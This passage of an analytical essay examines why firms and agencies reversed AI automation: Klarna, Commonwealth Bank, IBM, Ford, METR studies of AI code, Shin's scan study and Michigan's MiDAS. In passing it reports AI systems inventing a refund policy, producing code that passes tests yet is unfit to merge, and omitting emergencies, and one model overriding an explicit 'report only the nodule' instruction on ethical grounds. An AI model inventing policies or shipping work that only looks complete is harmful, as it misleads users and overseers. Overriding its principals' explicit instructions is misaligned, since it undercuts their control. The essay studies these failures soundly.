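In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that "what you end up having is lower quality". The Star carried the interview in *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). His next sentence was about investing in the quality of *human* support, though many people took his remarks as an admission that the chatbot had failed. He described a plan for Klarna to recruit its own people to replace "the few thousand human agents" it outsourced. The interview doesn't make clear whether he meant that the bot was poor, that cheap outsourced service was poor, or both.

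The new agents would log in from home and choose their hours, in what he called "an Uber type of setup". Klarna hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic customers. Two agents were working when he gave the interview, with pay starting at 400 kronor, or about $41. He also promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna kept shrinking in the meantime. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was still not replacing people who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents, and that it remained "AI-first". Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A few days after the Bloomberg interview, he said that 15 to 20 percent of employees leave such a company each year, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*.

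The actual fall in 2025 was in that range. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* lists 2,795 employees at the end of the year, 18 percent fewer than the 3,422 a year earlier. It also lists 354 consultants, and the company still used outside customer service agencies. The employee count alone shows no reversal, and saying that Klarna was "hiring humans again" leaves out the size of this reduction.

The assistant's share of the work grew as well. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But Customer Experience Dive noted that the company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Both can be true because in 2024 Siemiatkowski had defined the saving as the gap between what Klarna expected to pay its suppliers and what it would actually pay, so Klarna could report a saving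 even if its bill rose. Klarna also had 32 percent more active users than a year earlier, so service and operations cost less per user.

By mid-2026 that was no longer true. In the second quarter, the same costs rose 14 percent, from $51 million to $58 million, while active consumers rose 8 percent (Klarna, 2026). Revenue rose 27 percent, so the costs still fell as a share of revenue. Better human service might explain the increase per customer, but so might more complicated products or changes in operations, which Klarna does not report separately.

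As of late 2026, Klarna has kept its assistant and extended its use of AI. In November it gave a small group of users another assistant, which helps with shopping, returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. It is unclear how far the freelance scheme has grown beyond its first two agents. The reversal is partial, since Klarna put money back into human service and promised to keep it available but left the simple questions to the assistant.

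It is also hard to say how much worse the service became. Leggett said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle nuanced questions. But Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after the launch, in results for the quarter that ended just before its chief executive spoke of lower quality. Both could be right, because if two thirds of chats are simple and go well, the average score can stay level while people with difficult problems get worse service. The claim that the assistant scores as well as human agents has a similar problem. If human agents get mostly the harder conversations, equal scores do not show that the assistant is as skilled as they are.

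### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles among its own employees after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. It claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Information Age reported that the Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

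Both sides could have been telling the truth about the calls. A bot can deal with 2,000 calls a week that would otherwise have reached a person while the total rises for another reason, such as a change to the bank's products. Staffing needs depend on how many calls still reach people and how long they take. Overtime is good evidence of that workload, because an employer does not normally pay extra for hours it doesn't need. But the account came from a union fighting the cuts, and the bank did not publish its call figures or rosters.

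The claimed fall of 2,000 calls a week also looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. A full-time week in Australia is usually 38 hours, so 45 people work about 1,710 hours a week. Each missing call would have had to take 51 minutes to free that much time. If an average call took 10 minutes, including the notes afterwards, the bot saved about 333 hours a week, or roughly nine jobs. Even if agents spent only half their paid time on calls, it would have saved about 18. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or the 45 people may have had other duties that it thought it could drop. Still, anyone with these figures could have questioned the cut without knowing anything about the bot's answers.

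After weeks of pressure from staff, the bank withdrew the redundancies. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", apologised, and promised to review its processes. The employees could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or still take redundancy. Because the bank cancelled the cuts before they had fully taken effect, damage had little time to build up and become visible.

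The bank has never published a list of what the bot missed. In its statement, it said it had misjudged how many people it needed, which could have happened even if the bot handled every call it took correctly. The case is therefore good evidence of a staffing mistake but very weak evidence about hidden oversight. The mistake was also small relative to the whole operation, since the 45 roles were just under 2 percent of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre staff.

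In 2026 the bank cut many more jobs, mostly in technology. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) lists about 300 early in the year, 176 in July and 172 in September. By the union's count, the year's total had passed 1,000, while the bank said that more than 500 of those affected had moved into other roles there. The union accused the bank of advertising similar jobs in India. The bank denied that the July jobs were going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. In November, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about AI and offshore job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

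Few of these later cuts involved people who answered customers' calls, so they aren't evidence that the bank was right about the voice bot. They show that the bank had not decided to stop cutting jobs when it withdrew the earlier set of redundancies.

### IBM's HR assistant

Lists of reversals often include IBM. Information Age, for instance, said the company rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI, but IBM has given a different account.

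IBM employees can ask an assistant called AskHR about matters such as pay and holidays. IBM has said that AskHR resolves about 94 percent of requests, though its published case study applies the figure to common questions. With the times in the invented example, a bot that closed 94 percent of all contacts and left only hard ones would save about 81 percent of the work. But a figure for common questions could leave out many unusual ones, such as a dispute over parental leave in two countries, which may take most of an HR adviser's day.

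In 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs and that AI might replace about 7,800 of them over five years. That forecast is probably the origin of a story that IBM fired 8,000 people in HR and then hired them back. In May 2025, Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR staff, and that IBM's total employment had risen because the savings allowed it to hire more programmers and salespeople.

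On Krishna's account, IBM had moved money from one kind of work to another. This wasn't a reversal, because hiring a programmer doesn't restore the work of an HR adviser.

A closer match is IBM's announcement in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, with redesigned jobs. Junior HR staff would spend less time answering questions themselves and more time stepping in when a chatbot fell short. This work exists because the automation has limits, but it isn't clear that IBM had ever tried to do without it. The announcement shows only that a company reporting 94 percent containment still wanted people to handle the remaining questions and correct the bot.

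### What the remaining customers need

If a bot takes the simple questions, staff are left with cases that need judgement. But customers do not sort their problems into simple and difficult ones before they write, and a case can look simple to everyone except an experienced agent.

Suppose a lender's customer who has lost her job asks a bot how to change her payment date. The bot explains the steps correctly, she follows them, and the lender counts the contact as contained, meaning handled without an agent. An agent looking at her account might have noticed that this was her third change since March and asked whether something was wrong. Moving the date again will not help her, but a payment plan might.

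The agent would then have to judge how serious the situation is. Someone who is short of money until Friday needs something different from someone who can't buy food. The agent may also need to make an exception within set limits, such as waiving late fees up to £50 without asking a manager. And if three other customers have rung that morning because the app moved their payment date by a month instead of a week, the agent may realise that the lender has a fault to fix. A system that handles each conversation separately would miss the fault and count four successful contacts about payment dates.

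The published cases support parts of this account better than others.

| Human work | What the sources document | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the question asked is not the real problem | Leggett said customers complained of generic answers to nuanced questions | That agents used to find the underlying problem in the same cases |
| Judging severity | Klarna trains staff to notice signs of illness, bereavement or money trouble | That its assistant missed such signs |
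| Making exceptions within limits | Klarna's staff can offer payment holidays, waive fees and write off balances | That customers who dealt only with the assistant lost this help |
| Reporting a fault that many customers share | Klarna classifies complaints by cause and looks for trends | That agents on ordinary calls had been spotting faults earlier |

Klarna's annual report is fairly explicit about the second kind of work. Staff are to use discretion and common sense, and can act on what a customer tells them without always asking for documents. This discretion makes the job hard to reduce to rules. It also means staff can be too generous or treat similar customers differently, which is presumably one reason quality assurance teams review these cases.

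A bot may be able to do this work too. A current system could easily be told to look for repeated changes of payment date, and it can compare thousands of conversations much faster than an agent can. But the lender would have to know that the pattern mattered, give the system access to the account history, and decide what the system may offer. As with the accounts clerk's checks, there may be no record that agents were doing any of this. A later section covers techniques for finding such work before jobs are cut.

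Two failures outside these companies are better documented because the mistakes became public. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline argued unsuccessfully that it was not responsible and had to pay the customer $880. McDonald's tried automated drive-through ordering for three years before giving it up. Ivanova recalled that the system had tried to add bacon to an ice cream and had given one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. A person at the window would probably have asked whether the customer really wanted that, even without a written rule that orders should make sense, which is too obvious for anyone to write down.

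The two mistakes differ in how easily a company would notice them. A driver who ordered ten nuggets complains at once if the order is wrong. The Air Canada customer got a plausible answer and acted on it, and a system that counts closed conversations would have recorded that conversation as a success.

### Measures that would show a failure

No single figure would reveal all of these problems, and most also have an innocent explanation. The following figures are useful mainly in combination, with records that start before the bot was introduced.

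- **Repeat contacts.** A company should count how many customers whose contact the bot closed get in touch again about the same problem within, say, 30 days, by any route. If it counts only chats, it will miss the customer who gives up on the bot and phones. Klarna's reported 25 percent fall in repeat inquiries is the best published evidence in its assistant's favour. Customers who simply give up do not appear in this figure.
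- **Complaints, refunds and corrections.** These reveal wrong answers that customers at first believed. They can arrive months after the conversation, so a good first quarter means little.
- **Overtime, waiting times and supervisors answering calls.** These respond within days when a company has cut too many people. They also rise when demand does, so managers need to look at the number of contacts alongside them.
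- **Time per contact among human staff.** In the invented example, this rises from an average of 7.3 minutes to 15 when the bot takes the simple questions. The staff are no slower. If the average does not rise, the bot may be passing simple questions on to people or closing hard ones that it should have passed on.
- **Requests for a person at the start of a chat.** At Klarna in 2024, about 30 percent of customers did not use the assistant, most commonly because their first message was "Agent". Siemiatkowski blamed their experience with other companies' chatbots. If he was right, the share should fall as customers get used to a better one.

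A company can do well on most of these measures and still fail a small group badly. If 2 percent of customers are in serious financial trouble and the bot handles all of them poorly, the overall satisfaction score will barely move. The lender in the example could check for this by reading a sample of closed conversations with customers who later missed a payment, looking for cases where the bot answered the question correctly but an agent would have asked a follow-up question.

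## Engineering and software: faults that no requirement names

A customer who gets a wrong answer may complain the same day, but a weakness in a car's design can stay hidden until hundreds of thousands of people are driving the car. Carmakers therefore try to find faults while the car is still being designed. Ford has said it overestimated how much of this work AI could do.

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters in June 2026 that the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would be enough to produce a high-quality product, Quartz reported. A design requirement is a written condition that a part must meet, such as the pressure a hose must withstand. Software given every requirement can quickly check a drawing against them all, but the requirements cover only the failures that somebody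 thought of and wrote down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* quotes Poon as saying "adjusting" instead of "ingesting", which obscures his meaning.

### Who the 350 engineers are

Ford added the engineers over about three years. Some were former employees and others came from its suppliers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Ford said in a statement that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" (Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*). On its own site, Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veterans. Promotions might account for the difference, but the company has not explained it.

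These engineers do not have to keep up with daily production schedules. They run mandatory weekly design reviews and, before a design reaches a factory, look for ways a part could fail. They also train junior engineers and correct the AI tools, partly by rebuilding the data the tools learn from.

The executives' published remarks do not support the common story that Ford replaced these people with AI and then had to ask them back. Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* gives a version of that story, saying that Ford hired engineers "after AI-related layoffs". The remarks also do not support Rosenholtz's conclusion that the engineers are there temporarily, to train their own replacements. Poon said that many of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems. Stan noted that Poon was vague about why they left, and a company can lose the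 same knowledge through ordinary retirements. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but nobody has shown that AI took over those jobs or that the 350 people used to hold them.

Ford's case still counts as a reversal, because its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company "brought back technical specialists" after its automated quality systems fell short. But the hiring began in about 2023, so at least some of those systems must be that old. Ford has not named them or described any fault they missed, so the case is poor evidence about current models.

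### What a camera can check

Ford is happy with another of its AI systems. Cameras on the assembly line, many of them ordinary smartphones, check, for example, whether a worker has connected a hose or electrical plug properly. If something looks wrong, the system alerts the worker, who can fix it before the car moves on. Ford told Rogelberg that it has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants and that they have made millions of inspections. The company praised their consistency but gave no figures for missed faults or false alarms.

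The cameras and the veterans catch different faults. Suppose an engineer moves a coolant hose three centimetres to make room for a new bracket. The hose is long enough, the clamps are strong enough, and the drawing meets every requirement. On the assembly line, a camera confirms that each hose is fully pushed on. But at the weekly review, a veteran remembers a van model on which a hose in that position rubbed against a bracket whenever the engine idled and began to leak after two winters.

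The camera would correctly pass all of these cars, because every hose is on properly. It checks for a loose hose, a defect somebody had already named, while the veteran is working out which defects this design could have. Her memory of the van is a good reason to look at the bracket, though the new engine may shake less and the hose may be fine.

A camera system can catch a fault that nobody has named if engineers train it on pictures of good assemblies, so that it flags anything unusual. Ford's manufacturing chief, Bryce Currie, has spoken of AI vision systems that help identify anomalies. But a system trained this way compares each car with others of the same design, so if the hose is too close to the bracket on all of them, that spacing will look normal.

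### What Ford's quality figures can support

When Poon spoke, Ford had just ranked first among mass-market brands in a survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power. Owners of new Fords reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles, against 156 for second-placed Nissan (JD Power, 2026). Ford had ranked tenth a year earlier. Ford says it has since improved by 41 problems per 100 vehicles, which implies a previous score of 193.

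The whole industry improved that year, from 192 problems to 175. If Ford had only kept pace, it would have gained 17 of its 41 points, which leaves 24 to explain.

The veterans may not account for much of those 24 either. Ford says its biggest gain was in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections), where it was 11 points better than the industry average, and it credits better software for that. Those 11 points are nearly half of its total lead of 23. The survey also counts anything that bothers an owner, and the largest single source of improvement across the industry was cupholders. It covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so a hose that starts to leak after two winters could not appear in these figures.

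Recalls do cover that kind of fault, and they look much worse for Ford. It had more recalls in 2025 than any carmaker had ever had in one year (Wehner and Genovese, 2025, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*). By late June 2026 it had issued 51 more, covering over 11 million vehicles. At that rate it would finish the year with about 105, fewer than in 2025. One recall covered 4.4 million trucks, according to Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026). A software fault could disable the brakes and indicators on a trailer the truck was towing.

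Galhotra has an interest in calling recalls a lagging measure, but he is right, since many of the recalled cars are older than the new design reviews. If the reviews work, Fords from the 2026 model year should have fewer recalls by the age of three than Fords from 2022 did. Recall counts also depend on how readily a company admits faults. The US road safety regulator fined Ford in late 2024 for failing to comply with recall rules, and Ford agreed to change its process, which may have raised the count.

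Ford's warranty costs were lower in 2025 than in 2024, according to Fox 13's *Ford ranks as the top mainstream brand*. Chief executive Jim Farley has spoken of saving "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" on warranties and recalls. A saving of $500 million would be only about a tenth of the $4.8 billion a year that recalls were costing Ford in mid-2024, by Rogelberg's account.

Even if all these figures had improved sharply, they would not show that the veterans were the cause, because Ford changed so much else. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager, and it has replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It brought suppliers into the design process earlier, which it says helped cut problems at new-model launches by 30 percent in a year. It set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests.

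The best evidence would probably be the notes from the weekly reviews, but Ford has published nothing of this kind. With those notes, an engineer could check whether a written requirement already covered each weakness that a veteran found. If most were covered, Ford mainly needed better tools for applying its own rules. The veterans were catching weaknesses that no tool could have found from those rules if only a few were covered.

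### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

The gap between meeting the written checks and being fit for use is easier to measure in software. A software project has both automated tests and *maintainers*, the people who decide whether to *merge* a change (accept it into the project's main code). Researchers can run the tests on a piece of AI-written code and ask maintainers whether they would merge it.

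*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) describes a small comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from earlier that year, 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but when METR reviewed code by hand, it found none that was ready to merge. It estimated that a change that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken without AI. The model had done useful work, but a manager who relied on the tests would have thought the job was finished.

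METR followed with a larger comparison in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written changes from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests.

The maintainers were not perfectly consistent judges. METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR adjusted for this by treating 68 percent as a score of 100, so a model whose changes they accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50. The "roughly half" figure includes this adjustment. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because they could not revise their work after a rejection, as a human developer normally would after reading the comments.

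Newer models do better, and newer benchmarks try to measure directly whether changes are fit to merge. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, introduced one in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). It grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The best score in Anthropic's comparison, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), was 49.1 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2. METR's half was a share of changes that had already passed their tests, and its tasks were different, so the similar figures don't show that nothing has changed since METR's study.

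Suppose an online shop has a bug that sometimes applies a discount twice. An AI agent fixes it, and all the shop's tests pass. The maintainer rejects the change for two reasons. The code now rounds each price to the nearest penny before passing it to the accounting program, which expects unrounded prices, so the monthly totals will be slightly off. The agent has also copied the discount rule into a second file. When the shop changes its discounts next year, somebody will probably update one copy and forget the other.

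An automated test runs the code and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Nobody had written one for the accounting program because nobody had touched the rounding until now, though someone could easily write one today. The copied rule is harder to catch this way because both copies currently give the right answer. The trouble will come from what someone does later, so running the code cannot reveal it.

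*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) gives similar examples of conditions that a change can break while passing nearby tests. The changed code may no longer work with older versions of the software, leave a usable record for auditors, or run fast enough. AI systems have also tended to rewrite far more code than the problem required, which gives reviewers more to read and creates more places for errors. The paper makes a theoretical argument without new experiments, but some of its examples come from a METR trial in which experienced developers worked on their own projects with AI tools from early 2025. They were 19 percent slower with the tools while believing they were faster, and some complained that the AI missed the need to stay compatible with older versions. The slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI tools, but the complaint is about information that was in the developers'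 heads, and a better model would still need a way to get it.

### An emergency next to the nodule

In the examples so far, nobody had written the missing requirement down. A system can also omit something it is able to recognise, because its instructions were about something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with descriptions of chest scans.

Each of the 64 descriptions mentioned a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and a far more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models received every description with each of three instructions. One asked for all clinically significant findings, another asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strictest told the model to report only the nodule.

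When asked for everything significant, the models reported the emergency in nearly every case. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. Under the strictest instruction, none of them reported it. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenes, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

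The two OpenAI models mostly did what the instruction asked. They completed the nodule work-up in about nine out of ten cases, so they would have scored well on a test of nodule assessment.

The result was similar for images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. While counting, the two OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything in the image, the four models mentioned the star in 79 to 96 percent of cases.

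Three larger models then worked through 24 of the written cases. Under a narrow instruction, GPT-5 never reported the emergency, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent. However, GPT-5 often reached its output limit, and only nine of its cases were usable for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the emergency in 96 percent of cases even when the instructions forbade mentioning other findings and said that doing so would count as a failure. In one answer, it wrote that it could not "ethically ignore" the finding.

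Shin concludes that the difference comes from the model's family, not its size. That may be right, but age could also explain it, since Opus 4.8 was the newest of the seven models and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Models on sale in December 2026 may not behave like GPT-4o, and they may not all behave like Opus 4.8.

The largest effect may also be a little overstated. Two language models judged the answers, and an answer counted as reporting the emergency only if both agreed that it did. By that count, GPT-4o missed the emergency in 92 percent of its answers. A second round of judging the same answers found that it omitted the emergency in 80 percent, which would still be alarming in a hospital. The difference probably comes from answers on which the judges disagreed.

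### Did the models fail to notice?

Shin compares the result to *inattentional blindness*, in which people miss something obvious because they are concentrating on something else. In the best-known experiment, volunteers counted basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In a later version, 83 percent of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan, even though many of them had looked straight at it.

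The scan experiment cannot distinguish a model that failed to register the collapsed lung from one that registered it and left it out. Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by pointing out that the volunteers, whose instructions were to count passes, were too. But researchers asked the volunteers afterwards whether they had seen anything unusual, and they said no. Nobody asked the models, in the same conversation as the nodule work-up, whether the patient had any other problem. The models answered the open instruction in a separate conversation.

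The instruction to mention nothing else is especially weak evidence of blindness, because a person who obeyed it would write the same report. The request for a detailed work-up is much better evidence, since it forbids nothing. A further test suggests that the length of the answer matters. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the emergency. With three questions, the average grew to 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 again mentioned the emergency in 88 percent of its answers. This looks more like a model leaving the emergency out of a short answer than failing to detect it. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed at zero throughout, so length is not the whole explanation. Shin claims only that the behaviour resembles the human kind, and that its cause is probably different.

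The cause makes no difference to a hospital patient, but it matters to whoever fixes the system. A sentence in the instructions inviting the model to mention anything dangerous may be enough if the model detects the emergency but leaves it out. If the narrow task keeps the model from detecting the emergency at all, a separate review of the same scan is safer.

The experiment bears on ordinary jobs because employers often automate a job by turning its description into instructions. A mechanic paid to change tyres will tell a customer that his brake pipe is corroded, even though nobody asked her about brakes. A tyre-changing robot may have a camera that could easily pick up the corrosion, but the customer won't hear about it unless somebody made reporting it part of the robot's task.

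People are not reliably better at this, as the radiologists show. Shin also cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who were asked to rule out a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye. A mechanic with nine minutes per car may also stop looking at brake pipes. A firm that brings people back and gives them a checklist and a quota could therefore end up with the same blind spot as its software. Ford took its reviewers off the production schedule and told them to look for anything that might fail, which may matter as much as their years of experience.

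### Once somebody has found the fault

Supporters of automation can reply that an unstated requirement can be written down. Once the veteran has mentioned the hose, Ford can add a rule that coolant hoses must sit at least three centimetres from any bracket. Software can then apply the rule to every drawing for the next 30 years, including when the veteran is ill or has retired. Similarly, the shop can add a test for unrounded prices.

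This is a good reply, and companies should act on it more often than they do. Automated checks are also far better than people at repetition, since no team of engineers could recheck 100,000 things by hand the week before a launch. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported Poon's point that Ford can quickly rerun the whole set of tests after a late change to a car's software.

How much is left for people depends on the fault.

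| Fault | Can someone write a check for it? | What the check leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A hose is not fully pushed on | Yes, and a camera can apply it to every car | Deciding what to do when the picture is unclear |
| A hose rubs against a bracket | Yes, as a minimum distance | Realising that it could happen, the first time |
| A discount rule exists in two places | Partly, since software can find copied code | Judging whether this copy will cause trouble |
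| A new kind of part fails in a new way | Not yet | Finding the fault |

The written list also needs maintenance. Suppose Ford switches to a tougher hose that can rub against a bracket for 20 years without harm. The three-centimetre rule now only makes the engine bay harder to design, but an engineer who doesn't know about the van will be afraid to delete it. Ford would have to record the reason along with the rule. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers only the properties somebody specified.

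A person doesn't have to do the searching. After GPT-4o mini wrote its narrow report on each of the 24 cases, Shin asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reread the case and flag any critical finding the report had left out. GPT-4o mini had omitted all 24 emergencies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every one. On 24 similar cases with no emergency, it raised three false alarms.

Those results are encouraging, but the samples are small. With 24 out of 24, the true success rate could be as low as about 86 percent, and with three false alarms, the true false alarm rate could be from 3 to 32 percent. False alarms also add up when emergencies are rare. If a hospital uses this system on 1,000 scans and 10 contain an emergency that the first report left out, a false alarm rate of one in eight means about 124 false alarms for 10 real ones. A doctor who has to check every alarm may soon start to skim them.

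The task was also easier than the one Ford's engineers have. Every emergency was stated in the description and is in any medical textbook, so the second model only had to recognise it. The veteran in the example had to connect a drawing that broke no rule with a van the drawing did not mention.

A carmaker could test whether a current model can do that too. It could take designs from ten years ago that met every requirement, ask both the model and a group of veterans what might go wrong, and compare their answers with the warranty claims that followed. It would have to choose faults that never became public, because the model may have read about the recalls.

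## Public benefits: removing case officers' checks

The mistakes of two government systems are much better documented than those of any of these companies, because auditors, courts and a royal commission investigated after the systems had done a lot of harm. Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud from 2013 to 2015. Australia's welfare department used software from 2015 to 2019 to demand money back from people who had received benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

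Michigan's software followed decision trees that people had designed, and the central calculation in Australia's was a division by 26. Neither system resembled a language model, so both are weak evidence about what current AI can do. But both agencies acted on cases that no officer had looked into, and the records show the consequences fairly precisely.

### From a payroll mismatch to a fraud finding

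The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began operating in October 2013. The agency had wanted software that could decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals' 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*

Northern Express followed a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while receiving unemployment benefits. She had to report her pay for each week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the figures did not match.

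Suppose she earned $300 in the first week and $100 in the second. She would have reported $200 for each week. An officer who added up the fortnight would find that her reported and actual earnings both came to $400, and could see that she had hidden no income. Her benefit for one of the weeks might still need correcting, but a reporting mistake made without intent to deceive is not fraud.

MiDAS could take a case from the first flag to the collection of money without anyone doing that calculation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps in a lawsuit that claimants brought.

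| Step | What MiDAS did | What no person had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Found a discrepancy between records | Ask whether an innocent explanation fitted |
| Questionnaire | Posted questions to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days | Make sure she had seen them |
| Finding | Counted silence, or certain multiple-choice answers, as fraud | Decide whether she had meant to deceive anyone |
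| Collection | Took tax refunds and part of her wages once the 30 days for an appeal had passed | Check the finding before taking the money |

The questionnaire was the claimant's chance to explain, but some people never saw it. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so it sent questions to people who had stopped receiving benefits and no longer used their accounts. The district court found that in other cases it failed to send the questions at all. Martin won a year and a half after the letter accusing her arrived, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the very end.

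Many people still worked on these cases. The district court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes what some of them did. The head of the collections unit did not help decide who had committed fraud and could not stop a collection. Her staff told callers who wanted to dispute a finding to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. Another unit sent files on bankrupt claimants to the state's lawyers without reviewing the documents in them. A manager counting staff would have seen people at several points in the process, but none of them was responsible for checking whether the fraud had happened.

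### What the 93 percent error rate covers

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The system's best-known error rate, 93 percent, comes from a review of only some of those cases. Two other error rates cover different groups. One is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The other is the state auditor's, reported in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

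| Cases | Who looked again | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000 that the computer decided alone | The agency, in 2016 | 93% wrong |
| 14,454 of about 28,000 that the computer identified and staff had some part in | The agency, by May 2017 | 47.5% overturned |
| Fraud findings that people appealed | Judges hearing the appeals | Fraud upheld in 8% |

Applying 93 percent to all 53,633 cases would give about 50,000 false accusations, which is an overestimate. If the rest of the second group resembled the part the agency had reviewed by May 2017, the total would be roughly 33,000, or two thirds of the cases in the first two groups. That total may include people who were overpaid because of an honest mistake, since overturning a fraud finding does not show that the original payment was right.

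The appeals figure is the hardest to interpret, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21 percent of appeals that had nothing to do with fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

Staff involvement may not explain why the error rate was 47.5 percent rather than 93 percent. The agency did not divide the cases at random, and staff may have worked on the ones where the evidence was already better. The 47.5 percent figure matters more than the difference, because it means that nearly half of the reviewed findings were wrong even with some level of human involvement.

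Wage averaging was much of the reason. In 72 percent of these reversals, or about 4,900 cases, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the claimant seems to have kept working secretly while on benefits, and an officer who accepts that figure will wrongly confirm fraud.

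Some errors also came from faulty software. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained show that a data import problem left MiDAS without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. An officer might have noticed an incomplete file and asked for the rest, but fixing the import would also have helped.

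### Warnings inside the agency

An agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees to find fraud, or had at least wanted them changed so that findings rested on substantial evidence. He said the advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell which director had received it.

The agency did act on later warnings. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, 22 months after the launch, because staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Their warnings were hidden oversight of the whole process, like the accounts clerk's warning about the letter A. The following month, a US Labor Department official told her that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make findings of fraud, which she disputed.

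From then on, only trained staff made fraud findings, and the agency announced a 2017 court agreement that recorded this practice. This counts as a reversal, like Ford's. In August 2017 the state finished its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). A separate class action by about 3,000 people ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

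In 2023, the Sixth Circuit ruled that Geskey and Moffet-Massey were immune from the four remaining claimants' suit over MiDAS, because those claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly made that procedure unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had been good enough.

### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

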